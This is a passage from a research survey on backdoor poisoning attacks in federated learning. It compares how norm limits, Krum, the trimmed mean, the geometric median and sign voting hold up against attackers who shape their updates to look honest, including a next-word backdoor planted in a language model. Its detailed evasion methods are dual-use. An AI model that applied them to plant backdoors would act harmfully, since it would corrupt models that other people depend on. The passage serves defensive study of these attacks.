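A penalty and a limit can lead to the same compromise. If the penalty in the example above is the squared length, the attacker minimises α(2 − x)² + (1 − α)x², and the best length is x = 2α. With α = 1/2, the length is 1, the same as with a limit of 1. Unlike a limit, a penalty only discourages unusual updates, so the result can still exceed the server's threshold.

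When the server checked only magnitudes, the simpler method of training the backdoor without constraints and then scaling the update to the permitted norm worked better than the penalty. Bagdasaryan and colleagues explain that unconstrained training increases the weights that matter most to the backdoor. The penalty worked better when the server compared the direction of each submitted model with that of the current shared model. An attacker can correct an update's length after training without changing its direction, but correcting the direction changes what the update does.

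### Attacks under a norm limit

In 2019, Sun and colleagues tested an attacker who knew the norm limit and trained within it. One of the 30 clients in every round was malicious and tried to make the model read certain writers' sevens as ones. A limit of 3 stopped this attack but a limit of 5 did not, although adding a little random noise to the average helped. The attack was weaker when it targeted more writers, partly because honest clients might hold correctly labelled examples of the same sevens.

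Sun and colleagues warned that better attacks might exist, especially for an attacker who could plan over several rounds. *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (Wen, Geiping and colleagues, 2022) presents one. The attacker estimates how other clients will change the model in the current and later rounds, and looks for an update that will still work after those changes. In earlier attacks, the attacker chose the update that worked best immediately.

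In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, one malicious client took part in 100 randomly chosen rounds out of the first 500. With ten clients per round, it supplied 100 of the 5,000 updates. Training then continued without attacks until round 2,000, and the server limited update norms throughout. After the last attack, the success rate of the backdoor averaged 73.8% when the attacker planned ahead, compared with 47.6% for the earlier method. Planning ahead also raised the average from 11.0% to 31.3% on a next-word task, but only from 26.9% to 29.9% on tweet sentiment classification.

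The same attack failed against Krum, Multi-Krum and the coordinate-wise median. It succeeded against the trimmed mean, though the backdoor faded sooner. All four rules reduced accuracy on the main task, the trimmed mean least. Wen and colleagues designed the attack for norm limits, so its failure against Krum doesn't show that Krum is safe. Baruch and colleagues had already defeated Krum in 2019 with a different backdoor.

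### RoFL's median-based limit

Lycklama and colleagues argue against a fixed norm limit because honest updates usually shrink as training converges, so a limit that fits the early rounds becomes too loose later. Their system, RoFL, can instead use 1.5 times the median norm of the current round's updates. If five clients report norms of 4, 5, 5, 6 and 500, the mean is 104, but the median is 5 and the limit is 7.5. The median is reliable as long as fewer than half the reported norms are malicious. Setting the limit at the median would constrain half the updates and slow training.

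In the experiments, the resulting limits ranged from 0.24 to 0.86 on handwritten digits and from 1.96 to 2.81 on CIFAR-10, and did not slow training on the main task.

A later version of the RoFL paper tests the attack of Wen and colleagues and seems to contradict their result. With one malicious client in every round, the attack failed on common inputs, such as typical sevens, where its ASR stayed below 10%. But it worked on rare inputs, reaching an ASR of 50% after 75 rounds for European-style sevens and after 500 rounds for Southwest Airlines planes.

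The type of input probably explains the disagreement. Wen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 trigger was an artificial pixel pattern that appeared in no honest client's images. When Lycklama and colleagues added such a pattern to common inputs, the attack succeeded on those too. Their limit was therefore effective against backdoors that conflict with honest clients' data, but much less effective against others.

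Defenders cannot keep lowering the norm limit without risking the model's accuracy on its main task. On a word-prediction task where 5% of the 1,000 clients in a round were malicious, Bagdasaryan and colleagues stopped their own attack with strict clipping and heavy noise, but main-task accuracy also fell greatly.

### Backdoors that need little change

An attacker can also relax the trade-off by choosing an easier backdoor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained a model to complete a sentence about "pasta from Astoria" with a chosen word, and measured the norm of the scaled update needed for high backdoor accuracy:

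| Last word of the trigger | Word the model should suggest | Norm of the update |
|---|---|---|
| tastes | delicious | 26.7 |
| looks | delicious | 45.7 |
| is | amazing | 37.3 |
| is | delicious | 53.3 |
| is | palatable | 89.5 |

The norm was lower when the trigger ended in a rarer word or the suggested word was more common. If the server limited each client's update to a norm of 15, the easiest of these backdoors would require at least two clients and the hardest at least six. Planting several backdoors at once increased the norm.

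*Concealing Backdoor Model Updates in Federated Learning by Trigger-Optimized Data Poisoning* (Zhang, Gong and Reiter, 2024) presents DPOT, an attack that adapts the trigger in every round so that the current shared model already tends to respond to it with the attacker's output. Malicious clients then train on partly poisoned data and don't need to alter their training software or their updates.

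A linear model shows why this hides the update. Suppose triggered examples have a share p of the training loss. The malicious gradient is then

(1 − p) × (gradient on clean data) + p × (gradient on triggered data).

If the model already gives exactly the chosen output on the triggered data, the second gradient is zero. The malicious gradient then points in the same direction as the gradient from the client's clean data but is shorter, three quarters as long when p = 0.25.

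In that extreme case, however, the attacker has only found an adversarial example, an input that the model already gets wrong, and the update plants no backdoor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues make a similar objection to pixel-pattern backdoors, since an attacker who must alter the input anyway could use an adversarial example against an unmodified model. DPOT is useful to an attacker only if the poisoned training makes the trigger more effective or keeps it effective as the model changes. Testing the same trigger on a model trained without the attack would show how much the poisoning adds.

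Zhang and colleagues report that DPOT undermined nine defences, including RFA, with 5% of clients malicious. However, the attacker cannot freely choose the trigger. DPOT relies on an artificial pattern that someone has to add to each input, so it cannot, for example, make a model misclassify every green car.

### Dividing the change among clients

Colluding clients can split a change that would stand out in a single update. Under plain averaging, four updates of norm 5 in the same direction have the same effect as one of norm 20. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that five malicious clients out of 100 could reach 50% backdoor accuracy while each update had an ordinary norm.

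Controlling more clients also helps the attacker under RoFL's limit. For backdoors on ordinary digits, Lycklama and colleagues found an attack success rate close to zero with two malicious clients out of 30, but above 50% with eight. On CIFAR-10, the attack had little success with two malicious clients out of 40, but its success rate exceeded 50% with 20.

Updates that share a direction may reveal that the clients are colluding, but varying the directions makes the sum of the updates shorter. Four updates of norm 5 have a sum of length 20 if they all point the same way, but only 5 × √4 = 10 if they are at right angles to each other. The attacker must then accept half the displacement or use 16 clients instead of four to restore it.

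*A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* (Lai, Khalil and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which all malicious clients steer the shared model towards the same backdoored model. Each client multiplies its update by a random number to make the updates less alike. The scaling changes the updates' lengths but not their directions, so two such updates in one round would still have a cosine similarity of 1.

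Lai and colleagues report that compromising 0.5% of clients produced attack success rates above 70% on 15% of the honest clients under robust training. They measure clients separately because an average can hide severe effects on a few of them.

### More attackers or a split trigger?

Attackers can also split the trigger among clients, rather than dividing an update. In a *distributed backdoor attack*, each malicious client trains on one piece of the trigger, such as one of four small bars, and the attacker later gives the model an input containing all four. The original version, DBA, seemed stronger and harder to detect than an attack by a single client with the whole trigger. But DBA also used more attackers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting the trigger.

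To separate the two effects, Lian and colleagues compared not only one attacker with a larger group, but also whole and split triggers within the same group:

| Comparison | Change in average ASR, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| One attacker → several, all with the whole trigger | +7.5 to +83.4 |
| Same attackers, whole trigger → pieces | −16.5 to +18.5 |

The second row covers comparisons in which both attacks had the same opportunity for tuning. On some small networks, splitting the trigger did much worse when it used settings chosen for the whole trigger, but this disadvantage disappeared after equal tuning. On CIFAR-10, splitting gave no benefit when the pieces were close together, as in DBA, but it helped when they were in the four corners of the image.

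Splitting the trigger did not make malicious updates harder to filter. On CIFAR-10, Multi-Krum accepted 5.2% of malicious updates trained on the whole trigger and 3.6% of those trained on pieces. The attack success rates were 9.4% and 3.0%, respectively. These tests used only image patches as triggers and repeated each setting five times. They did not include attacks that coordinate the updates themselves, for example by reducing each update's norm while keeping their sum the same.

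To compare attacks, Lian and colleagues define an *attacker budget* that includes the number of malicious clients, the updates they submit, the poisoned examples behind those updates, and their total weight in the aggregation. An attack that appears stealthier may simply have had a larger budget.

### What the attacker has to estimate

To match honest updates, an attacker needs to know what they look like. This is easiest under a published norm limit. Lycklama and colleagues assume that all clients know the limit, because honest clients have to shorten their own updates to meet it.

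Krum has no fixed, published limit, so an attacker who can't see the other updates has to estimate the norms of honest updates and how much those updates vary, usually by training on clean data. One clean update gives a single norm and doesn't show how much clients differ. Several malicious clients can compare their clean updates, but their data may differ from the honest clients' data.

A wrong estimate hurts the attacker most when the server rejects updates over a secret limit, because an update just over it has no effect. If the server clips updates instead, only guessing too low reduces how far the attacker moves the model. With the exact geometric median, neither error usually matters.

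Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed that an attacker can estimate the norms of honest updates fairly well from local training. By training on unusually difficult clean text, an attacker could estimate a norm that only the top 5% of honest updates exceeded. An attacker could also find the server's limit by trial and error, but would lose a client when the server bans it.

In the attack of Wen and colleagues, the attacker has to predict how other clients will train, so knowing the norm of honest updates is not enough. The attacker uses its own data in place of theirs. The attack worked better when the attacker had more images, but it was still notably successful with 100, even though each honest client had 500. Using random noise in place of the other clients' data did not work well. The attack became weaker as clients' data became more different, because the attacker's images then represented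 theirs less well.

Lai and colleagues argue the opposite, that when honest clients' data are more diverse, an attacker needs fewer malicious clients and can hide them more easily. Both findings are plausible because the attacks use different information. Heterogeneity makes honest updates harder to predict, which hurts an attacker who relies on predicting them. It also scatters those updates, so they do less to counteract malicious clients who all push towards one model. For simpler attacks, Lai and colleagues found that heterogeneity made only a modest difference.

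### Getting in and lasting

An update that looks honest can get a backdoor into the model, but later training may still remove it. When there was no norm limit, Lycklama and colleagues could plant backdoors on both common and rare inputs in a single round. Honest training almost eliminated the backdoors on common inputs within a few rounds, but the backdoor on rare digits lasted at least 200 rounds. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that backdoors planted very early in training also disappeared quickly, because honest updates were still making large changes to the model.

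Staying close to the current model can make a backdoor less stable. In image experiments by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the attacker trained with small steps to find a backdoored model near the current one. Backdoor accuracy fell soon after the attack and later rose again. They explain that most models immediately around the attacker's model lacked the backdoor, so the first honest updates moved the shared model out of the small region that had it. Larger steps prevented the initial fall but could produce a more unusual update.

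To measure persistence, researchers have to stop the attack and continue training with honest clients only. Lian and colleagues found that 12 of the 19 studies they reviewed did not report a period of honest-only training after the attack. A high attack success rate while malicious clients still participate may only show that these clients restore the backdoor as fast as honest training removes it.

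Lian and colleagues also recreated DBA's original setting, in which four attackers each send one scaled update, and then ran 100 honest rounds. Four attackers who split the trigger between them retained an attack success rate 8.5 percentage points higher than one attacker who sent a single update. Four attackers who each used the whole trigger retained 22.8 points more than that single attacker, and one attacker who sent four updates came within 6.1 points of the whole-trigger group. Most of DBA's apparent persistence therefore came from the number of malicious updates.

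## What do experiments show about matching, rule by rule?

If a rule's defense depends on how ordinary an update looks, the same backdoor should fail when its update stands out and succeed when it blends in. Four studies from 2026 and one earlier benchmark let us check this for several rules. Their results mostly show that robust rules weaken a backdoor whose update is much too long, but they differ on which rule is safest when the update has an ordinary length.

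### Fitting an update to Krum

Subramanian and colleagues designed the Krum-Proxy attack specifically for Krum and Multi-Krum. The attacker knows which rule the server uses but sees no honest updates. Instead, the attacker trains clean models on its own data, uses their updates as stand-ins for the honest ones, and adjusts the backdoored update to get a low Krum score among them. The paper compares Krum-Proxy with constrain-and-scale, the method that penalises unusual updates during training, and with a backdoor attack that simply scales up the update.

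The main test used CIFAR-10 and a small network with about 270,000 parameters. In each of 100 rounds, three of the ten participating clients were malicious. The attack success rates (ASR) after the last round were:

| Attack | Plain mean | Krum | Multi-Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled | 98.5% | 7.9% | 5.4% |
| Constrained | 100% | 76.0% | 99.5% |
| Fitted to Krum's score | 95.6% | 100% | 99.7% |

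All three attacks work under the plain mean, though the fitted one does slightly worse than the others. Under Krum, the scaled attack fails and the fitted one succeeds completely, as we would expect from a rule with a distance cut-off.

Under Krum, the constrained and fitted attacks differ less in ASR than they appear to in the table. Krum replaces the whole average with a single client's update, so the model can change abruptly from one round to the next, which makes the last round a noisy measure. Over the rounds after each attack had taken hold, ASR averaged 92.2% for the constrained attack and 98.6% for the fitted one. The attacks differed more in clean accuracy, which ended at 71.3% with the constrained attack, low enough for a server to notice, and at 91.8% with the fitted one. Subramanian and colleagues do not report how much these results vary between repeated runs.

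Krum selected a malicious update in 29 of 100 rounds, compared with 9 for an earlier attack. Random selection would have picked a malicious client in about 30 rounds. Matching honest updates therefore made a malicious update about as likely to be selected as an honest one, which was enough for the backdoor to succeed.

Under Multi-Krum, the share of malicious updates that the server included rose from 20.7% to 58.3%, or from 62 to 175 out of 300. It is unclear from the paper which attack produced the lower figure. If it was the constrained attack, then including a fifth of the malicious updates was enough for an ASR of 99.5%, and nearly tripling that share could have raised the ASR by at most 0.5 percentage points.

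With one malicious client per round instead of three, the fitted attack still reached 98.2% under Krum and 99.2% under Multi-Krum. It stayed above 98% at each of three levels of heterogeneity, although Subramanian and colleagues warn that very uneven data could make the attacker's stand-ins inaccurate.

### Staying close to the current model

*Beyond Corner Patches* tests an attack called SABLE, which uses realistic triggers. In one task, eight clients train a model to recognise hair colour in celebrity photographs from the CelebA dataset. All eight take part in every round, and two are malicious. The trigger is a pair of sunglasses edited to look natural in the photograph, and the attacker's chosen output is "black hair".

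The baseline attacker trains normally on poisoned data and doesn't scale the update. SABLE adds a penalty on the distance between the client's new model and the current shared model. This distance is the norm of the update, so the penalty is a form of norm control. SABLE also teaches the network to represent a photograph differently with and without the trigger, and limits changes to the parameters that matter most for clean data.

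The second task is to recognise traffic signs, with a small blue cap above a stop sign as the trigger. The networks are much larger than in the Krum-Proxy study. ResNet-18 normally has about 11 million parameters and VGG-16 more than 130 million. The table gives the average ASR over the last ten rounds of several runs, with its standard deviation:

| Task and network | Rule | Unscaled baseline | SABLE |
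|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour, ResNet-18 | Plain mean | 77.2% ± 4.8 | 81.3% ± 6.3 |
| Hair colour, ResNet-18 | Trimmed mean | 80.0% ± 3.5 | 86.5% ± 6.0 |
| Hair colour, ResNet-18 | Multi-Krum | 52.1% ± 0.8 | 84.5% ± 6.9 |
| Hair colour, VGG-16 | Trimmed mean | 84.7% ± 2.5 | 83.6% ± 2.3 |
| Hair colour, VGG-16 | Multi-Krum | 79.1% ± 9.2 | 94.5% ± 2.5 |
| Traffic signs, VGG-16 | Trimmed mean | 97.8% ± 1.5 | 99.4% ± 1.0 |
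| Traffic signs, VGG-16 | Multi-Krum | 63.4% ± 5.1 | 98.4% ± 0.8 |

SABLE gained between 15 and 35 percentage points under Multi-Krum. Under the trimmed mean, the change ranged from a loss of one point to a gain of 6.5, which is hard to distinguish from the variation between rounds and runs. This fits the idea that blending in helps most under a rule that rejects whole updates. However, SABLE also lowered clean accuracy with ResNet-18 under Multi-Krum, to 79.5% from the baseline's 89.9%.

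Some of the baseline's 52.1% attack success rate may not come from a backdoor. The task has only four hair colours, so a model guessing at random would answer "black" a quarter of the time, and the paper doesn't report the rate for a model trained without an attack.

In a separate test with ten clients, the researchers varied the share of malicious clients from 10% to 40%. When the share was low, SABLE's attack success rate was highest under Multi-Krum, then the plain mean (no defence), then the trimmed mean. Multi-Krum can do worse than no defence because it averages fewer updates. At 40%, SABLE's success rate reached 100% under all three rules.

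### An update that looks honest without trying

In *PVBRF-ID*, Aljumaily, Allami and colleagues (2026) studied a system that detects attacks on oilfield computer networks. They simulated ten sites, two of them malicious, and trained a very small model with 2,319 parameters for 30 rounds. The malicious sites used data that taught the model to classify attack traffic as normal whenever three input features took a certain value. These sites trained in the usual way and did not try to disguise their updates.

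In each round, the server computes a reference update from a small set of clean data. It accepts a site's update only if the update's norm is at most 3.5 times the reference's norm and its cosine similarity with the reference is at least −0.3. Two servers run these checks together on updates that neither can read alone.

Aljumaily and colleagues tested the ordinary backdoor update and the same update multiplied by three. The table shows the ASR over ten runs, with 95% confidence intervals:

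| Rule | Ordinary backdoor | Tripled backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Norm and cosine filter | 100% ± 0.1 | 87.2% ± 7.6 |
| Filter followed by clipping | 99.3% ± 0.9 | 4.8% ± 4.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 5.4% ± 5.1 | 5.6% ± 5.4 |
| Multi-Krum | 40.1% ± 36.9 | 0.4% ± 0.8 |

The ordinary backdoor reached 100% success with the filter, the same as under the plain mean. Aljumaily and colleagues explain that the backdoor updates were small and pointed in much the same direction as the reference. The attacker only had to train on poisoned data to produce an update that looked honest.

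The trimmed mean stopped both versions, probably because the trigger affects only a small part of the model. The trigger uses the three features that Aljumaily and colleagues ranked as least useful for the task, and these feed directly into only 72 of the 2,319 parameters. Honest sites probably change those 72 parameters very little, so large malicious values would stand out there. The server drops the three highest and three lowest values for each parameter, which is enough to remove both malicious ones.

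Under Multi-Krum, the ordinary backdoor either succeeded completely or failed almost completely in each run, so no run was close to the average of 40.1% (with an interval of ±36.9). According to the paper's text, the backdoor succeeded in five of the ten runs, but the average and interval fit four successes and six failures better.

### Why did tripling the backdoor backfire?

Clipping had almost no effect on the ordinary backdoor but nearly eliminated the tripled one. This is surprising, because two updates that point in the same direction become identical when the server clips them to the same length.

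The filter probably explains the difference, since it acts before clipping. In the first rounds of a run without an attack, the median honest norm was 1.22 times the reference norm. If backdoor updates are about as long, tripling brings a typical one to 3.66 times the reference, just above the limit of 3.5, and the server rejects it. A tripled update passes only if it was below 1.17 before tripling, and clipping then removes the extra length, so the attacker takes part in fewer rounds and gains nothing from tripling.

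Without clipping, the tripled updates that pass keep their full length, which could explain why the attack success rate (ASR) was still 87.2%. The ordinary backdoor is at little risk of rejection. The server clips updates to the reference norm, so an update at 1.22 times that norm loses only about a fifth of its length.

This explanation is an inference, because Aljumaily and colleagues describe the tripled backdoor as passing the norm limit and don't report how many of its updates the server accepted. The ASR fell to 4.8%, so the server probably rejected most of them.

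### What a tighter norm limit does to honest sites

A server could set a lower limit, but this would hurt honest sites. Aljumaily and colleagues compared several limits in runs without an attack. They ranked the sites by how closely each site's traffic mix resembled the server's clean data. They measured model quality by macro-F1, which averages a score between 0 and 1 over all traffic classes. The score falls with both missed cases and false alarms.

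| Norm limit, as a multiple of the reference | Honest updates rejected | Accepted from the most typical third of sites | Accepted from the least typical third | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 43.5% | 82.4% | 33.7% | 0.688 |
| 2.5 | 9.2% | 95.8% | 86.0% | 0.703 |
| 3.5 | 0.9% | 99.2% | 99.6% | 0.708 |
| 5.0 | 0.8% | 99.2% | 99.7% | 0.708 |
| Multi-Krum instead of a limit | 30.0% | 93.5% | 40.7% | 0.690 |

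At the tightest limit, the server rejected about two thirds of the updates from the least typical sites. Multi-Krum always rejects three of the ten updates here, most of them also from unusual sites. These sites hold examples of rare attacks that have not occurred at the other sites, so rejecting their updates removes some of the data most needed to train the model.

Even the limit of 1.5 is above the median honest norm, so a backdoor update with a typical norm would still often pass. The server would also reject many honest sites.

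Multi-Krum tends to select typical sites, which might also explain its all-or-nothing results. Each run divides the data among the sites differently, so Multi-Krum may accept the malicious sites in most rounds if they happen to receive typical traffic, and hardly ever if they receive unusual traffic. The paper does not test this explanation.

The cosine check did help against a different attack, in which three malicious sites tried to ruin the model with updates just under the norm limit. When the server checked only the norm, macro-F1 fell to 0.039, about as low as under the plain mean. When it also used the cosine check, macro-F1 was 0.571. An attacker who wants to ruin the model has to push it in a harmful direction, whereas the backdoor updates pointed in a direction the check accepted.

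### Does Krum ignore scaling?

In the aircraft-engine study, Mitra and colleagues trained a model with 30,018 parameters to predict when engines will fail. Four clients took part in all 50 rounds, and one of them planted a backdoor. The trigger was an abnormally low temperature reading, which made the model classify an engine close to failure as healthy. The malicious client trained normally on the poisoned data and didn't scale its update.

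Over five runs, the average attack success rate (ASR) was 94.9% under the plain mean (standard deviation 7.9 points), 49.8% under the trimmed mean (22.1 points) and 6.4% under Krum (10.0 points). In two of the five runs under Krum, the backdoor never worked. Without an attack, Krum made the model less accurate, raising its typical error in predicting remaining engine life from 16.6 to 18.7 cycles.

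Mitra and colleagues also tested untargeted attacks in which the malicious client multiplied its update by −2 or −10. Under Krum, the average prediction error was 23.81 cycles with either multiplier. They conclude that the multiplier doesn't affect Krum, because scaling an update doesn't change its direction and so preserves Krum's ranking.

That reasoning is wrong. Krum ranks updates by distance, and the squared distance between two updates u and v is

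‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2 × (u · v),

where u · v is the sum of their coordinate-by-coordinate products. Changing the length of u changes this distance. The multipliers in the experiment were also negative, so they did reverse the update's direction.

In the earlier five-client example, the honest clients send (3, 1), (2, 2), (2, 0) and (0, 1). If the malicious client now sends (2, 1), its update has a score of 2, the lowest of the five, so Krum selects it. If the client multiplies this update by ten and sends (20, 10), the score rises to 758, and Krum selects (3, 1) instead.

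Elsewhere in the paper, Mitra and colleagues give a simpler explanation for the identical errors. In any given run, Krum tended to select the same client whichever attack was under way. Multiplying by −2 probably already moved the malicious update too far away for Krum to select it, so moving it further made no difference.

The oilfield results contradict the claim. Tripling the backdoor update's norm left its direction unchanged but cut its attack success rate under Multi-Krum from 40.1% to 0.4%.

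Krum may also have succeeded in the aircraft study for another reason. Each score counts only one neighbour, so the two updates closest together always tie for the lowest score. Two clients had engines with one type of fault, while the other two, apparently including the attacker, had engines with two types. If the first pair had the most similar updates, Krum would have selected one of them whether or not there was a backdoor. Repeating the experiment with an attacker in the first pair would test this.

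Mitra and colleagues repeated the experiment with six clients, and the attack success rate (ASR) under Krum was 3.4%. With four clients and more complicated flight data, it was 16.1%. They acknowledge that four clients are too few for Krum's theoretical guarantee, which requires at least five when one client is malicious (f = 1).

### The geometric median

None of these four studies tested the geometric median. The most direct evidence comes from the benchmark by Dao and colleagues, which includes RFA, a rule based on the geometric median. The image tests used CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and handwritten characters with LeNet, a much smaller network. Attackers controlled 10% of the clients and took part whenever the server happened to select them. The attack began after the model had converged and ran for 300 rounds. The attack success rate (ASR) is the average over the last 30 rounds.

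In most tests the attackers sent unscaled updates. In a separate test, they all took part in a single round and scaled their updates to replace the model. The table shows a selection of the results:

| Data and attack | Plain mean | RFA | Trimmed mean | Norm clipping | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, fixed pattern | 58.2% | 81.0% | 82.6% | 48.9% | 5.1% |
| CIFAR-10, pattern split among clients | 37.8% | 61.6% | 42.3% | 9.5% | 1.8% |
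| CIFAR-10, edge cases | 46.6% | 54.0% | 57.3% | 46.8% | 32.5% |
| CIFAR-10, scaled, one round | 99.4% | 23.3% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 75.8% |
| Characters, fixed pattern | 65.2% | 99.4% | 85.6% | 66.9% | 0.2% |
| Characters, edge cases | 91.6% | 96.5% | 93.0% | 93.8% | 96.5% |
| Characters, scaled, one round | 87.6% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.6% |

RFA greatly weakened the scaled attacks, but against unscaled ones it was usually worse than no defence. Dao and colleagues tested five unscaled attacks on each of two datasets, and the ASR was higher under RFA than under the plain mean in eight of the ten cases. In the other two, the ASR under both rules was either 100% or below 1%.

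The direction of this result agrees with the earlier calculation, but that calculation predicts only a small difference in displacement for one attacker among ten clients at the honest norm, 0.11R compared with 0.10R. This difference seems too small to explain an increase from 58.2% to 81.0%, unless such differences add up over many rounds or have a large effect on ASR.

The size of the server's steps might also contribute. Dao and colleagues found that under the plain mean, a server that took larger steps both learned and forgot backdoors faster. On CIFAR-10, the ASR of the fixed-pattern backdoor stayed above 50% for 263 rounds after the attack under the plain mean, but for only 70 rounds under RFA. We would see this pattern if RFA took larger steps. On handwritten characters, however, the backdoor lasted longer under RFA (156 rounds) than under the plain mean (48 rounds), so step size can't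 be the whole explanation. The results also include no measure of variation between runs.

Two of the five attacks optimise the trigger against the current model. One of them, IBA, reached an attack success rate of about 100% under RFA on both datasets, and also under Krum. On CIFAR-10, its trigger already worked on up to 60% of test images before any poisoning. As with DPOT, some of this success comes from adversarial examples rather than a planted backdoor.

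Krum's 75.8% against the scaled attack on CIFAR-10 is harder to explain. Dao and colleagues suggest that the scaled updates were far from the honest ones but close to each other. If the updates are very distant, their closeness to each other gets them past Krum only if there are many of them. With ten clients, the number of attackers plus f would have to be at least nine. Otherwise, each malicious update would have an honest one among its nearest neighbours. Yet the trimmed mean stopped the same attack, which suggests that attackers did not dominate the round.

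### Why do the studies rank the rules differently?

The next table compares backdoors that the attacker neither scaled nor disguised. Any stealth these updates had came from ordinary training on poisoned data.

| Study | Model | Malicious clients per round | Plain mean | Trimmed mean | Krum or Multi-Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aljumaily and colleagues | 2,319 parameters | 2 of 10 | 100% | 5.4% | 40.1% (Multi-Krum) |
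| Mitra and colleagues | 30,018 parameters | 1 of 4 | 94.9% | 49.8% | 6.4% (Krum) |
| *Beyond Corner Patches*, hair colour | ResNet-18 | 2 of 8 | 77.2% | 80.0% | 52.1% (Multi-Krum) |
| Dao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 1 of 10 on average | 58.2% | 82.6% | 5.1% (Krum) |
| Dao and colleagues, characters | LeNet | 3 of 30 on average | 65.2% | 85.6% | 0.2% (Krum) |

The trimmed mean reduced the attack success rate considerably in the first two studies but not in the others. Model size might explain the difference, because a backdoor can spread over more coordinates in a large network, although the trimmed mean also did badly with LeNet, which is small. No study varied only the size of the model.

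The trigger may matter more. In the first two studies, it was an unusual value in one or a few input features, which enter the network through few parameters. In the other studies, it was a change to the image. An image network applies the same filters across the whole picture, so learning such a trigger alters parameters that clean images also use. Honest clients change those parameters too, so the malicious values stand out less.

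In the characters test of Dao and colleagues, which used the same network and clients for both triggers, the ASR under Krum was 0.2% for a fixed pattern and 96.5% for edge cases. Neither attack was designed to imitate honest updates, so changing the poisoned data was enough to defeat Krum.

The number of clients affects the attack success rate even under the plain mean. When Mitra and colleagues increased the number of clients from four to six, still with one attacker, the rate fell from 94.9% to 45.8%. If the aircraft study had started with six clients, every defence would have looked less impressive against that lower baseline.

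The experiments also differ in what the server knows. In a further CIFAR-10 test by Dao and colleagues, Multi-Krum used the exact number of malicious clients in each round, which a real server wouldn't know. It removed 83% of the malicious updates in the fixed-pattern attack, and the attack success rate was 12.2%.

The studies also measure the ASR at different times. Subramanian and colleagues mostly use the last round, and Mitra and colleagues use the round in which the model performed best on clean test data. The other two image studies average the ASR over the last 10 or 30 rounds, which makes their results less sensitive to one unusually high or low round.

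### What happens if only the norm changes?

The published tests of Krum-Proxy don't show how much norm matching helps, because none of them changes only the length of the attack's updates. Subramanian and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the attack and measured its average attack success rate over all 100 rounds under Krum. The rate was 88.1% for the complete attack and 86.2% without the term that lowers the estimated Krum score. It fell furthest, to 76.1%, when the attacker estimated honest behaviour from one clean update instead of several varied ones.

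Another variant tests matching more directly. It omits the final step, which moves the finished update towards a clean one and rescales it to a typical honest norm. The average attack success rate was 81.6%, a drop of 6.5 points. But this variant also omits a term that pulls the update towards clean ones during training, and it keeps a separate penalty for having the wrong norm. The drop therefore doesn't show how much norm matching contributes.

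*Beyond Corner Patches* varies the strength of SABLE's distance penalty by itself, but only under the trimmed mean. The attack success rate rose as the penalty went from weak to moderate and fell when it became too strong, while clean accuracy stayed fairly stable. We would expect this decline if the backdoor needs the model to change by some minimum amount. The study did not run the same test under Multi-Krum, where SABLE's advantage was largest.

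Aljumaily and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison because their tripled backdoor update differs from the ordinary one only in length. The longer update did much worse under Multi-Krum and no differently under the trimmed mean, as the calculations predict. But they tested only one multiplier on a tiny model, and they did not test the geometric median.

A more complete experiment would test the same backdoor at several lengths under each rule, with enough repeated runs to measure the variation. This would show whether ASR follows the displacements calculated earlier.

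## Can a server detect what norm and distance miss?

A backdoor has to change what the model does, so an attacker who matches the honest norm may still leave evidence in the signs of the update's coordinates, in its direction, or in how the client's model responds to certain inputs. Defenders have built detectors for each kind of evidence. These detectors often had excellent scores in their original evaluations but did much worse in later tests.

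### Voting on signs

Ozdayi, Kantarcioglu and Gel (2020), in *Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate*, let the clients vote on every coordinate. A positive value counts as +1 and a negative value as −1. The server adds up the votes and compares the size of the total with a threshold θ:

result in coordinate j = average of the values, if |total votes| ≥ θ; minus that average, otherwise.

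Where enough clients agree, the server takes a normal step. Elsewhere it steps in the opposite direction to undo whatever a minority may be trying to teach the model.

Each vote records only the sign of a client's value, so matching the honest norm doesn't help the attacker. In the earlier single-coordinate example, four honest values were positive, four were negative, and both malicious clients sent a positive value v. The vote total is 6 − 4 = 2, which is below the threshold θ = 4, so the server reverses the average from 0.2v to −0.2v. This moves the model as far away from the backdoor as the plain mean would have moved it towards the backdoor.

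The attacker does better where most honest clients happen to push in the attacker's direction. If five of the eight honest values are positive, the total is 7 − 3 = 4 and the step goes ahead. Reversals can also damage training when there is no attacker. If ten honest clients split six to four, the total is 2 and the server moves the model against the majority.

Ozdayi and colleagues allow any θ from one more than the number of malicious clients up to the number of honest ones, which is 3 to 8 in the example. The upper end seems too high. If all eight honest clients agreed and both attackers voted against them, the total would be 6, and a threshold of 8 would reverse the honest clients' unanimous vote. To prevent this, θ can be at most m − 2f, where f of the m clients are malicious. Since θ must also be at least f + 1, a suitable value exists only if fewer than a third of the clients are malicious.

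In the original tests on evenly divided data, the rule cut the backdoor's success from 100% to 0% on clothing images and from 88.6% to 9.0% on CIFAR-10. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Protect Federated Learning Against Backdoor Attacks via Data-Free Trigger Generation*, retested it on CIFAR-10 with 10% of clients malicious. They varied a parameter α that controls how evenly clients share the classes, with smaller values meaning more heterogeneity. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for this rule and for two other defences explained below:

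| Division of the data | No defence | Robust learning rate | FLAME | Trigger generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 91.7% | 3.9% | 10.9% | 2.3% |
| α = 1 | 88.9% | 0.8% | 87.2% | 2.3% |
| α = 0.5 | 92.8% | 8.3% | 93.8% | 2.5% |
| α = 0.1 | 97.0% | 89.4% | 98.9% | 7.4% |

Sign voting worked until the data became very uneven. It also lowered clean accuracy by about eight percentage points on evenly divided data. On handwritten digits, raising the malicious share from 10% to 20% raised the attack success rate from 1.8% to 99.3%. The last column shows the researchers' own method, which they had more reason to tune well than the competing methods.

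### Clustering by direction

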